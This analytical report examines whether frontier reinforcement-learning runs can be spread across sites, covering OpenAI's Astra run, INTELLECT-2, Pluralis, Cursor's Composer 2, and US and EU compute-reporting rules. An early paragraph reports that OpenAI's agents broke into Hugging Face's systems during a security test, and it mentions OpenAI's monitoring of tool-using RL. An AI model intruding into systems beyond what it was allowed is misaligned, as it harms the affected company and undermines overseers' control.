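OpenAI also treats its largest RL jobs as separate runs that it can postpone and restart. In July 2026, during a security test, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its "largest planned frontier RL run" remained on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

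OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that OpenAI restarted "the large frontier RL run" on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. It had held back some larger RL runs, meant for future versions of Astra, longer than its other training. OpenAI doesn't explicitly say that the restarted run was one of these, and it doesn't give the run's size or location.

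The episode is good evidence that a leading developer plans RL in large runs, with one distinctly bigger than the rest. It is weaker evidence about whether an outsider could notice such a run start or stop. The public learned of the pause from OpenAI, after the fact, and the chips reserved for the largest run may have been used for something else in the meantime. Patel and AJ also point out that developers can keep improving a model with further RL after its release, so a large total of RL compute may build up over several runs.

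OpenAI's new safeguards are another reason to keep RL at one site, because more sites would mean more environments to secure. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for systems that run code written by its models, and many Astra jobs had to wait while engineers moved them to secure environments. It also monitors all RL that involves tools for its more capable models, which takes roughly 20% as much computation as the inference being monitored. A developer that adopts similar safeguards would need somewhat more hardware for the same run.

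According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that the released version of Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman calls it OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips. His statement fits the claim by Kan and colleagues that GPT-5.5's training never reached the scale OpenAI and Nvidia had advertised, though it would also be true if GPT-5.5 had trained on exactly 100,000 chips.

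When the interviewer asked Brockman whether Astra was built on a new pretraining run, he declined to discuss internal details, so the share of RL in the run remains unknown. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects 400,000 chips to come online for what follows Astra.

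## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning across volunteers' computers

In May 2025, the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model whose RL took place mostly on volunteers' computers. These computers generated the rollouts and sent them over the internet to one trusted cluster, which computed all the updates.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, report on two weeks of training with two main experiments. The shorter one asked the model to reason for 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, and the main run asked for 2,000 to 10,000. Both started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Anyone could join, and the volunteers' hardware included full H100 servers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the number of participating machines at more than 800, but some volunteers may have contributed several. *INTELLECT-2*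 thanks 18 contributors by name or online handle, though the list may be incomplete, and two of the handles look like those of its own authors.

### Generating and training at the same time

Over the internet, a synchronous run would have to wait in every round for the weights to arrive, on top of the usual alternation between generation and training. INTELLECT-2 used asynchronous RL to avoid this:

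1. The trainer finishes a round of updates and publishes the new weights, a file of 62 GB.
2. Relay servers pass the file on in pieces, so the volunteers' machines can start downloading before the relays have all of it. The transfer took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 megabits per second.
3. Each machine checks that its copy is intact, attempts the tasks that the system assigns to it, and uploads the results. In the shorter experiment, the first file arrived about 10 minutes after the transfer ended.
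4. Trusted validators check a sample of the uploads, usually within a minute. A full batch of verified attempts was ready about 22 minutes after the transfer in the shorter experiment and 29 minutes after it in the main run.
5. All this time, the trainer works on attempts that came from older weights. This took it about 22 minutes per round in the shorter experiment and 21 in the main run.

The overlap let the trainer start a new round about every 22 minutes in the shorter experiment, using attempts generated with weights that were two rounds old. Without it, each round would have taken 14 + 22 + 22 = 58 minutes.

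Jaghouar and colleagues describe the overlap as nearly perfect in both experiments. The main run's figures don't quite support that, because a batch took eight minutes longer to collect than to train on. Machines with fast connections received the weights early and could start sooner, which may have made up some of the difference.

### How much delay training tolerates

An attempt made with old weights comes from an earlier version of the model than the one being trained. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that training on such attempts does little harm, because a slightly outdated model still produces correct reasoning worth learning from. The trainer also compares how likely each token is before and after an update and limits the influence of tokens whose probability has changed a lot.

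Before the main run, Prime Intellect tested the effect of delay by repeating an earlier synchronous experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With delays of up to four steps, the reward rose just as it had with no delay. That model was about a twentieth of INTELLECT-2's size, and its context was limited to 2,048 tokens, so the test is weak evidence about large models on long tasks.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) later found a limit to how far rollouts can fall behind. In *ECHO-2*, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters using rollouts that were 3, 4, 6 or 11 steps behind. The results stayed within roughly 5% of synchronous training at delays of up to six steps, but training became unstable at 11.

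A "step" means different things in these systems. One step in ECHO-2 contains two weight updates, while one round in INTELLECT-2 contains eight, so ECHO-2's six-step delay covered 12 updates and INTELLECT-2's two-round delay covered 16. The delay a system can tolerate also depends on the size of each update. Song and colleagues cite an analysis in which the largest stable learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the delay, so a developer can tolerate a longer delay by lowering the learning rate, which makes the model learn more slowly.

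They also give a formula for how fast the distant machines must work to keep the trainer busy:

attempts needed per minute = k × R / (k × T − B)

R is the number of attempts the trainer uses per step, T is the length of a step, and B is the time it takes to distribute the weights, with both times in minutes. The trainer sends out new weights every k steps. The table applies the formula to INTELLECT-2's shorter experiment, where R was 4,096, T was 22 and B was 14.

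| When the trainer sends new weights | Attempts needed per minute | Relative to instant transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, with instant transfer | 186 | 1 |
| Every step | 512 | 2.75 |
| Every second step | 273 | 1.5 |
| Every fifth step | 213 | 1.15 |

ECHO-2's default rule pairs sending weights every fifth step with a maximum delay of six steps. A developer who can accept that delay needs only about 15% more generating capacity than one with a perfect network. The extra capacity needed may be smaller, because the formula assumes that machines produce nothing useful while new weights are being sent.

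### How much of the work lay outside the cluster

Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 used 4.5 times as much computation for inference as for training. The volunteers, who ran the inference, therefore did about 82% (4.5 / 5.5) of the computation. Elsewhere they round the ratio to four, which gives 80%.

This is far more than the quarter of the FLOP that generation takes when the trainer uses every token once. The main reason the paper gives is that the system discarded groups of attempts that had all succeeded or all failed, and collected more until it had a full batch of useful ones. But generating a token takes a third of the operations of training on one, so a ratio of 4.5 would mean that volunteers generated about 13.5 tokens for every token the trainer used, and the paper doesn't say how much the system discarded. The ratio might instead describe the capacity of the volunteers'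 hardware.

Song and colleagues later reran the shorter task on the same base model with Prime Intellect's software. They used eight H100s for training and ten for generation, so only 56% of the chips did work that could have been done elsewhere. Their list of matched settings doesn't mention the filter, and a difference in filtering may explain much of the gap. The 82% is best read as the result of one run. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share to grow as tasks get harder, because more attempts will fail and give the model nothing to learn from.

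The rerun cost $1,914 for 100 steps at $2.90 per chip-hour, which works out at 22 minutes per step, the same as in the original. Prime Intellect's trusted training cluster may therefore have been no larger than one server with eight H100s, drawing about 10 kilowatts.

### How Prime Intellect checked the volunteers

Volunteers earned rewards for accepted work, so they had a reason to cheat, for instance by running a smaller model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to catch them. While a machine generates text, it condenses the numbers that the model's final layer produces into a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so an answer of 10,000 tokens needs only about 80 kilobytes. A validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the results with the fingerprints. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the method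 accepts small deviations but rejects the larger ones that another model or a lower precision would cause.

Checking text is up to 100 times faster than generating it, according to Jaghouar and colleagues, because the validator already has the whole text and can process its tokens in parallel, as a trainer does. Validators can reduce their work further by checking only a random sample. Making the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%.

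In their own tests, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or precision. But a volunteer could still produce a valid fingerprint by writing the answer with a small model and then running it once through the large one. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also checked how probable each token was under the large model, since text from another model contains too many unlikely tokens. They also checked that answers had not stopped early. A formula assigned the tasks so that volunteers could not pick easy ones, and the system expelled machines that submitted invalid work.

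Prime Intellect later used a second version of TOPLOC in SYNTHETIC-2, a project in which volunteers produced synthetic data on hardware ranging from gaming cards to large clusters.

TOPLOC makes it practical to use strangers' computers, but it does not keep a run secret. Every INTELLECT-2 volunteer received a complete copy of the model, and the project recorded contributions on a shared ledger. A developer trying to hide a training run would use its own machines, so it would have much less need for TOPLOC. An inspector, however, might want a similar tool to check whether a site is running what its operator claims.

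### A small gain on someone else's model

INTELLECT-2 scored only slightly higher than the model it started from. Jaghouar and colleagues published these results, in per cent:

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 32B distilled from R1's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 69.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 65.1 | 58.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.1 | 67.8 | 64.1 | 55.1 |
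| GPQA Diamond | 66.3 | 66.8 | 71.6 | 65.2 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 81.5 | 82.7 | 72.0 |

The largest gain over QwQ-32B was 2.2 points on AIME 2024, less than one of that test's 30 problems is worth. The score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, fell by 1.9 points. Prime Intellect acknowledges in *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) that large improvements were hard to get because Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B extensively with RL. The model also failed to learn to keep to a requested length, one of the run's two aims.

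The distance between computers probably wasn't why the model improved so little on its base model. The reward for correct answers rose during training, and delay caused no measured harm in the 1.5-billion-parameter test. But because the improvement was so small, we can't conclude from this run that distributed RL would produce gains like those between GPT-4o and o1.

Nearly all of INTELLECT-2's ability came from Alibaba's earlier training. QwQ-32B builds on Qwen2.5, which Alibaba says it pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. For a model of 32 billion parameters, that gives:

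6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Prime Intellect's own training used far less compute than the pretraining. Attempts in Song and colleagues' rerun averaged about 4,000 tokens. At that length, a round of training on 4,096 attempts takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Two weeks of uninterrupted 22-minute rounds would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.6 × 10²² including generation at the reported ratio. If attempts in the main run averaged 10,000 tokens, the total would be about 4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1% of the pretraining compute.

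INTELLECT-2 shows that volunteers' computers can communicate well enough to train a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, but not that they can replace the large cluster that made the base model.

### Distributed rollouts in 2026

Dispersing Grok 4's RL would probably have cost xAI more, but dispersal can be cheaper for a developer who rents hardware. ECHO-2 keeps its trainer on four A100s in a data centre and generates rollouts on RTX 5090 gaming cards, with bandwidth limited to imitate ordinary internet connections. An A100 cost $3.06 an hour to rent and an RTX 5090 cost $0.35. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Song and colleagues reached the same accuracy for 33% to 36% less than a system that used A100s for everything.

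The saving depends on which chips the gaming cards replace. In the rerun of INTELLECT-2's task, replacing ten H100s with 76 RTX 5090s cut the cost by only 4.6%, and rewards rose at about the same rate. Few developers would manage 76 scattered machines to save 5%, but the result means that dispersing the work need not cost them more.

ECHO-2's machines also forward the weights to one another in chains, so the trainer's outgoing traffic doesn't have to grow with the number of sites. Prime Intellect had rejected direct transfers between volunteers as a security risk because participants would have seen each other's internet addresses.

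The clearest improvement in a model came from a smaller run by Pluralis Research, another company working on decentralised training. *RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi, July 2026) describes how the company used 14 Macs in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto to generate rollouts for a model with 8.3 billion parameters. One of the Macs was Miahi's laptop, which he kept using during the run. A single Nvidia B200 chip on the other side of an ocean did the training. The model learned to answer biomedical questions by searching 16 million paper abstracts, and its success rate on new questions rose from 29% to 63%.

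The run took about 17 hours, with 444 training steps of about 140 seconds each. The rollouts typically came from a model two versions old, or about eight weight updates behind. The Macs also ran the model at lower precision than the trainer, so the probabilities the two computed for a token differed by more than 20% in 6.5% of cases, compared with 3.1% in an ordinary setup on one chip. Miahi kept training stable by ignoring some updates where the difference was large in absolute terms.

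Ordinary internet connections were enough because the trainer sent only the weights that had changed, typically 82 MB instead of 9 GB. All traffic went through a commercial cloud storage service, and the Macs downloaded about 230 GB of weights in total.

This is the company's own account of one narrow task, but it is better evidence than INTELLECT-2 that a model can learn a lot from distant, mismatched hardware. It is weaker evidence about large models, because each Mac had to hold the whole model. Thirteen or fourteen Macs were enough to keep one B200 busy, so a trainer with 1,000 B200s would need about 14,000 Macs, and a frontier model wouldn't fit on most of them.

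### Could the internet supply a frontier run?

Miahi estimates that Pluralis's software could reach about 8 gigawatts of idle consumer hardware, as much power as several of the largest data centres. The estimate counts all of these machines, whether or not their owners have agreed to take part. Epoch AI thinks the number whose owners agree will be the limit on decentralised training.

Epoch AI is fairly optimistic about the technical side, even for pretraining. It calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second and no special methods. But a method called DiLoCo lets each machine train alone for up to 500 steps before it shares its changes, and compression can reduce the amount of data it sends. Going from one group of machines to eight wastes about a third of the computation, and Epoch AI's simple extrapolation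 to 10,000 groups suggests that a run would need six times as much computation for the same result. RL volunteers avoid this loss because they never exchange gradients.

By December 2025, the largest decentralised pretraining runs over the internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than Grok 4. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031, if both trends continued.

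Epoch AI doubts that growth can continue at that rate for so long, judging by earlier volunteer networks. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, comparable to the computation used to train GPT-4. The hardware behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre capable of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Bitcoin, unlike Folding@home, pays its participants. Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough computation for it this decade.

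Regulators may have to deal with such networks well before they reach the frontier. The largest active one that Epoch AI found was running at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a rate that would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 129 days. Epoch AI warns that decentralised projects limit which models a regulator can reach by watching large data centres.

Consistent with the forecast, Prime Intellect next used a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger run with the same kind of asynchronous RL. The forecast applies less to a company or government that already owns chips at several sites, because such an owner would not need to recruit anyone and could send the weights to its own machines without giving the model to strangers.

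## Composer 2: reinforcement learning across three regions

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding editor, released Composer 2, a model whose RL used chips in three regions. It is the strongest public evidence that RL near the frontier can be spread across regions. Composer 2 has over 30 times as many parameters as INTELLECT-2, and its coding ability was close to that of the best models at the time.

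Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 instead of pretraining a model from scratch. It chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing three open models from Chinese developers. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and activates 32 billion of them for each token. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued pretraining the model on text that was mostly code, then ran RL on software tasks in simulated sessions of its own editor.

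### Where the work ran

Cursor divided the RL among several services that could fail or grow independently:

- One cluster computed all the weight updates.
- Fireworks AI, a company that rents out inference, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe.
- Ordinary processors in four regions ran the software that the model was working on. Each attempt had its own virtual machine, and a single cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of them.

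Some of these services failed partly or completely during the run without stopping the training job. The RL was asynchronous, like INTELLECT-2's, and the chips generating attempts could switch to newer weights partway through one.

The main reason for this arrangement was a shortage of large clusters. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that very large contiguous clusters are hard to find on the market. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI adds that a cluster twice the size would have been much harder to get. Generation doesn't need such fast links, so Cursor could also run it on cheaper or older chips.

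Cassano counts four clusters in total, but Fireworks AI quotes him as saying "3 (sometimes 4)", perhaps because Cursor borrowed capacity. When few customers were using Composer 1.5, the previous model, Cursor used some of the chips that served it to generate rollouts. An observer outside the building would have been unlikely to notice the switch, since the chips stayed in place and did almost the same work.

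Cursor also trains its model on data from customers' sessions. It collects signs of whether users liked the model's work, updates the weights and, according to its product page for Composer 2.5, ships an improved version several times a day. Cassano calls this method inefficient for now because chips sit idle for long periods, and Cursor uses it only to refine a model that is already good.

### Sending a trillion parameters

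At one byte per parameter, a full copy of the model is about 1,040 GB, which would take 14 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit line. Dzhulgakov says a training step took 5 to 15 minutes, so the generating clusters could have fallen behind at every step.

Cursor instead compared each new version of the model with the last one and uploaded only the differences to shared cloud storage. Each generating cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the new version exactly, without a direct connection to the trainer. Cursor reports that the differences compressed to "a handful of gigabytes", assumed to be 5 GB in the table.

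| What crosses the network | Size | Share of the full model | Time on a 10-gigabit line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, one byte per parameter | 1,040 GB | 100% | 14 minutes |
| Dzhulgakov's rough figure, 20 times smaller | 52 GB | 5% | 42 seconds |
| Average in Fireworks AI's sample setup | 22 GB | 2% | 17 seconds |
| Composer 2, "a handful of gigabytes" | 5 GB | 0.5% | 4 seconds |

The estimates differ by a factor of ten, but even the highest would let an update finish well within a training step. The lowest is plausible because, if 0.5% of a trillion weights change in no particular pattern, just recording their positions takes about 6 GB. In practice, Dzhulgakov says, an update usually reached the other clusters in under a minute, and the inference servers paused for perhaps 30 seconds to install it.

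Fireworks AI also sometimes sends a full copy, so the total saving is smaller than the table suggests. Its reported reduction of 94% over 50 steps implies about two full copies in that period. The company sells this service and has an interest in arguing that giant clusters are unnecessary, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on trusting the company. A 100-gigabit line could carry even the full model well within a step, so compression mainly allowed Cursor to use ordinary connections.

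### Why so few weights change

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured the effect on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the form the generating chips use, about 99% of the weights stayed identical from one step to the next, and the share never fell below 98%.

This isn't because RL ignores most of the model. About 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step. The cause is rounding. Trainers usually keep each weight at 32 bits, but the model runs on a copy in a 16-bit format called BF16, which stores only two or three significant digits. An update typically changes the rounded copy at once only if it is larger than about

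smallest visible change ≈ |w| / 256

where w is the weight. Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into updates, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, which was 3 × 10⁻⁶ in these experiments. For a weight of 0.02, the smallest visible change is about 7.8 × 10⁻⁵, or 26 times the size of one update. The small changes accumulate in the trainer's 32-bit copy until the rounded value finally moves, so the generating chips receive them late but don't lose them.

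A higher learning rate would change more weights, but training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so keeping RL stable also keeps the updates small. Two versions eight steps apart still shared more than 98% of their weights, so a site that misses a few updates can catch up with little data transfer.

Other measurements are similar. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that a similar method reduced communication by a factor of about 100. In the talk *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (2026), Jiang, an engineer at the cloud company Modal, describes a run with 8-bit weights in which 0.15% of the weights changed in the first step and about 0.5% in later steps. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports 0.4% to 0.5% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

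Jiang left open whether updates would stay small with Muon, an alternative to Adam that Moonshot and DeepSeek have adopted. The 1.7-billion-parameter experiments suggest they would, since almost no weights changed when Muon used the same learning rate. But *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* treats the effect as a fault, because the copy of the model that generates rollouts lags behind the copy being trained. It proposes a different rounding rule. If developers adopt that rule, more weights could change at each step, which could make updates larger.

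Sending differences rather than full copies also creates the risk that a single error will persist in every later version, because each update builds on the previous one (*NeMo-DCR*, 2026). *NeMo-DCR* presents a system for trillion-parameter models that can recover from interrupted or repeated deliveries. Addressing the risk requires careful engineering but no extra bandwidth.

### How good was the result?

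Cursor tested Composer 2 against its base model and other companies' models. The scores below are percentages from tests with Cursor's own software. Figures in brackets are those each developer reported for its own model.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (base) | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
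| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored 25.3 points higher than its base model and 2.6 points lower than GPT-5.4. However, Cursor built this benchmark from its own engineers' coding sessions and trained Composer 2 to work with the same tools. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, Composer 2 gained 14.4 points over its base. It trailed GPT-5.4 by 4.8 points in Cursor's tests, but by 13.4 points using OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.4. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored only slightly higher than Moonshot reported for the base model.

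On these scores, "near-frontier" is a fairer description of Composer 2 than Cursor's "frontier-level coding model". *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the next version, Composer 2.5, third on its index of coding agents, which is some independent support for the "near-frontier" description.

Cursor credits the 25.3-point gain to both continued pretraining and RL. It doesn't report benchmark scores for the model between the two phases, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. In Cursor's tests on a smaller model from Alibaba, versions that had learned more from continued pretraining earned higher rewards after identical RL.

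Cursor's charts for Composer 2 show that both the average score and the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed kept rising during RL itself. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems instead of just repeating its best existing ones more reliably.

Comparing Composer 1 with Composer 1.5 shows the effect of additional RL more clearly, because Cursor started both from the same pretrained model and used 20 times as much RL for the second. Scores rose by 6.2, 9.0 and 7.9 points on the three benchmarks. Composer 1 had already been through RL, so these gains are only part of RL's total effect. They are modest for 20 times the computation, which fits Ord's view of the returns to RL, though he studied different tests.

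### What stayed in one place

Cassano says that Cursor "can't do a global training cluster". The cluster that computed the weight updates also handled continued pretraining, which Cassano describes as almost at pretraining scale. Using three regions therefore doesn't mean that Cursor divided the work equally among them.

The share of RL that can run outside the main cluster may also be smaller than older systems suggest. Dzhulgakov describes a conventional split of one-third of the chips for training and two-thirds for inference. Cassano attributes that ratio to badly optimised inference software. He says inference should in theory need only a third as many chips as training, or a quarter of the total, but he doesn't give the ratio Composer 2 reached.

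If Cassano is right, better inference software makes RL harder to disperse in one respect. A developer needs fewer chips altogether, but a larger fraction of them must be in the same place as the trainer. With 20,000 chips, a developer could place about 13,000 away from the trainer under the conventional split, but only 5,000 at Cassano's theoretical ratio.

Splitting the trainer itself across sites may become possible. In Miahi and Belilovsky's method, several sites train separately for a few steps, as in DiLoCo, and then exchange only the changes large enough to alter the rounded weights. The results matched ordinary DiLoCo on four models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, each exchange shrank from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB, and a connection of about 2.6 gigabits per second was enough to keep the chips busy 90% of the time.

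Scaled up in proportion, a model the size of Kimi K2.5 would need to send about 250 GB per exchange, which takes a little over three minutes on a 10-gigabit line. That is practical with steps of 5 to 15 minutes. But going from 7 billion parameters to a trillion is a large extrapolation, and the experiments covered only mathematics problems.

### How much computation did it take?

Cursor hasn't published the run's total chip count, power draw, length or FLOP. Cassano says the company has "tens of thousands of GPUs, not millions", but that includes chips for customers and other research. The technical report names the Nvidia B300 as the chip used for continued pretraining and describes how the software divided the model, but neither detail reveals the size of the cluster.

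The base model is easier to estimate. With 32 billion active parameters, each trillion tokens of pretraining takes about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Cursor doesn't give Moonshot's token count. If it lay between the 14.8 trillion of DeepSeek-V3 and the 32 trillion of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, then:

6 × 32 billion × (14.8 to 32 trillion) ≈ 2.8 to 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and Moonshot would have needed about 52 trillion tokens to reach it.

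Cursor's addition may have been larger. Composer 2.5 has the same base as Composer 2, and Cursor states that 85% of Composer 2.5's computation went into additional training and RL. If this means 85% of all the FLOP, including Moonshot's, the total is the base model's compute divided by 0.15, or 1.9 to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cursor's modifications would then have taken a model whose base was below 10²⁵ FLOP past that level, which matters for the rules on companies that modify other companies' models.

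Cursor doesn't define its percentage, though. It could be a share of chip-hours or cost, in which case the share of FLOP would be smaller because RL has lower utilisation. Even if the additional computation were half what the 85% implies, the total would still exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in this range. The full additional computation would occupy about 5,000 to 80,000 H100s for 100 days at 5% to 35% utilisation. Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic could reduce that number considerably.

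Cursor had made a similar claim about an earlier model. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) says that post-training took more computation than pretraining the base. Outsiders can't check this because Cursor gave no figures and didn't name the base, which Composer 1.5 shares with Composer 1. When Composer 1 came out, Simon Willison noted on his weblog that Sasha Rush of Cursor had avoided the question of whether it started from an open model. If the base was small, exceeding its pretraining computation would not have required a very large run.

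### The move to Colossus

Cursor spread its training across regions partly because it had too few chips in one place, but it soon gained access to far more. In April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Cursor said it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and would use xAI's Colossus infrastructure. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that SpaceX would provide tens of thousands of chips to train Composer 2.5.

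Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training on harder tasks, including 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, but doesn't say where the training took place. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* quotes Elon Musk as saying the model was "partially trained on Colossus 2". A month later, IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) described Composer as already in joint training on Colossus. Some of the training probably moved to a larger site, but it is unclear how much, or whether that part was RL.

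The evidence is better for Cursor's later models. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Cursor said the new model would use ten times as much total compute and cited Colossus 2's capacity, equivalent to a million H100s. The companies later released Grok 4.5, their first jointly trained model. Its training started from a new pretrained model and continued on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, according to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!*. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports that training used tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips.

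SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor now expects to use "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world". Cursor also plans to keep releasing models of Composer's size, according to its *Introducing Grok 4.5*. It is not clear from these announcements whether rollouts still run in several regions.

Cursor's choices suggest that a company at the frontier will use a very large site when it can get one, especially if it wants to do its own pretraining. A monitor that watches such sites would be more likely to notice Cursor's current work than the run behind Composer 2. A developer that can't get a large site, or wants to avoid one, could still download a strong base model and follow Cursor's published method if it has a cluster big enough for the trainer.

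## Which runs would reporting rules and a proposed treaty catch?

For about 15 months, the United States had a reporting rule for single large sites. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report any very large computing cluster they owned or acquired, including its location and total computing power. The order supplied its own definition until the Secretary wrote a better one. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), a reportable cluster had:

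- "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter";
- a network "of over 100 Gbit/s" linking those machines, directly or through one another; and
- a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

At the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a cluster would need about 101,000 chips to meet the last condition, and they would draw about 120 MW. The order didn't specify a precision, so about 51,000 chips might have been enough in 8-bit arithmetic.

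Under a separate test for models, developers had to report current and planned work on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The test set no condition on location, so computation counted the same whether it was done at one site or ten. A cluster of 101,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 to 77 days at the utilisation assumed earlier for pretraining.

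Whether the cluster test catches a dispersed run depends on the kind of training. In Epoch AI's hypothetical pretraining run across 23 sites, the smallest site would have about 300 MW, so every site would have been reportable. In the earlier calculation for a dispersed Grok 4, the main site has at most 26,000 chips and the others about 5,000 each, so no site would have been reportable. The model test would still have applied if the run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

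The order called for regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers' training runs. By default, a run would have to be reported only if it met both tests, using more than 10²⁶ operations and taking place on a cluster that met the single-site definition. A foreign developer could therefore have stayed outside this rule by dividing a run of any size among clusters too small to meet that definition.

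### What the EU counts

The EU's AI Act applies its threshold to models, wherever their chips are. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took a "cumulative amount of computational resources" above 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

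The Act almost certainly treats RL as a form of training. Recital 97, quoted in a European Commission consultation paper (2025), lists "self-supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning" among the usual methods. The recital doesn't explain which computation to count, so developers have to use the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* summarises the rule as covering all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

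Rollouts should count under that rule, because the trainer calculates its updates from them. Excluding them would also be odd, since discarded synthetic examples count. At INTELLECT-2's reported ratio of inference to training, excluding rollouts would leave more than four-fifths of the run's computation uncounted.

Distillation can fall outside the count, since the exemption for public synthetic data covers reasoning examples that someone else has published.

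The European Commission also uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as its main sign that a text-generating model is a general-purpose model. DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2 both exceed it because of the compute used to train their base models. Providers of such models must document how they trained them, including the computing resources and energy used, and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. But a provider may be exempt if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and the model is below the systemic-risk level. Regulators may therefore have no right to this documentation for some of the models that other developers are most likely to build on.

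These obligations began on 2 August 2025, five days before OpenAI released GPT-5. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. PPC Land gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

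### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, a company that trains someone else's model further becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training computation. It then has to document its own changes and new training data, but not the whole model.

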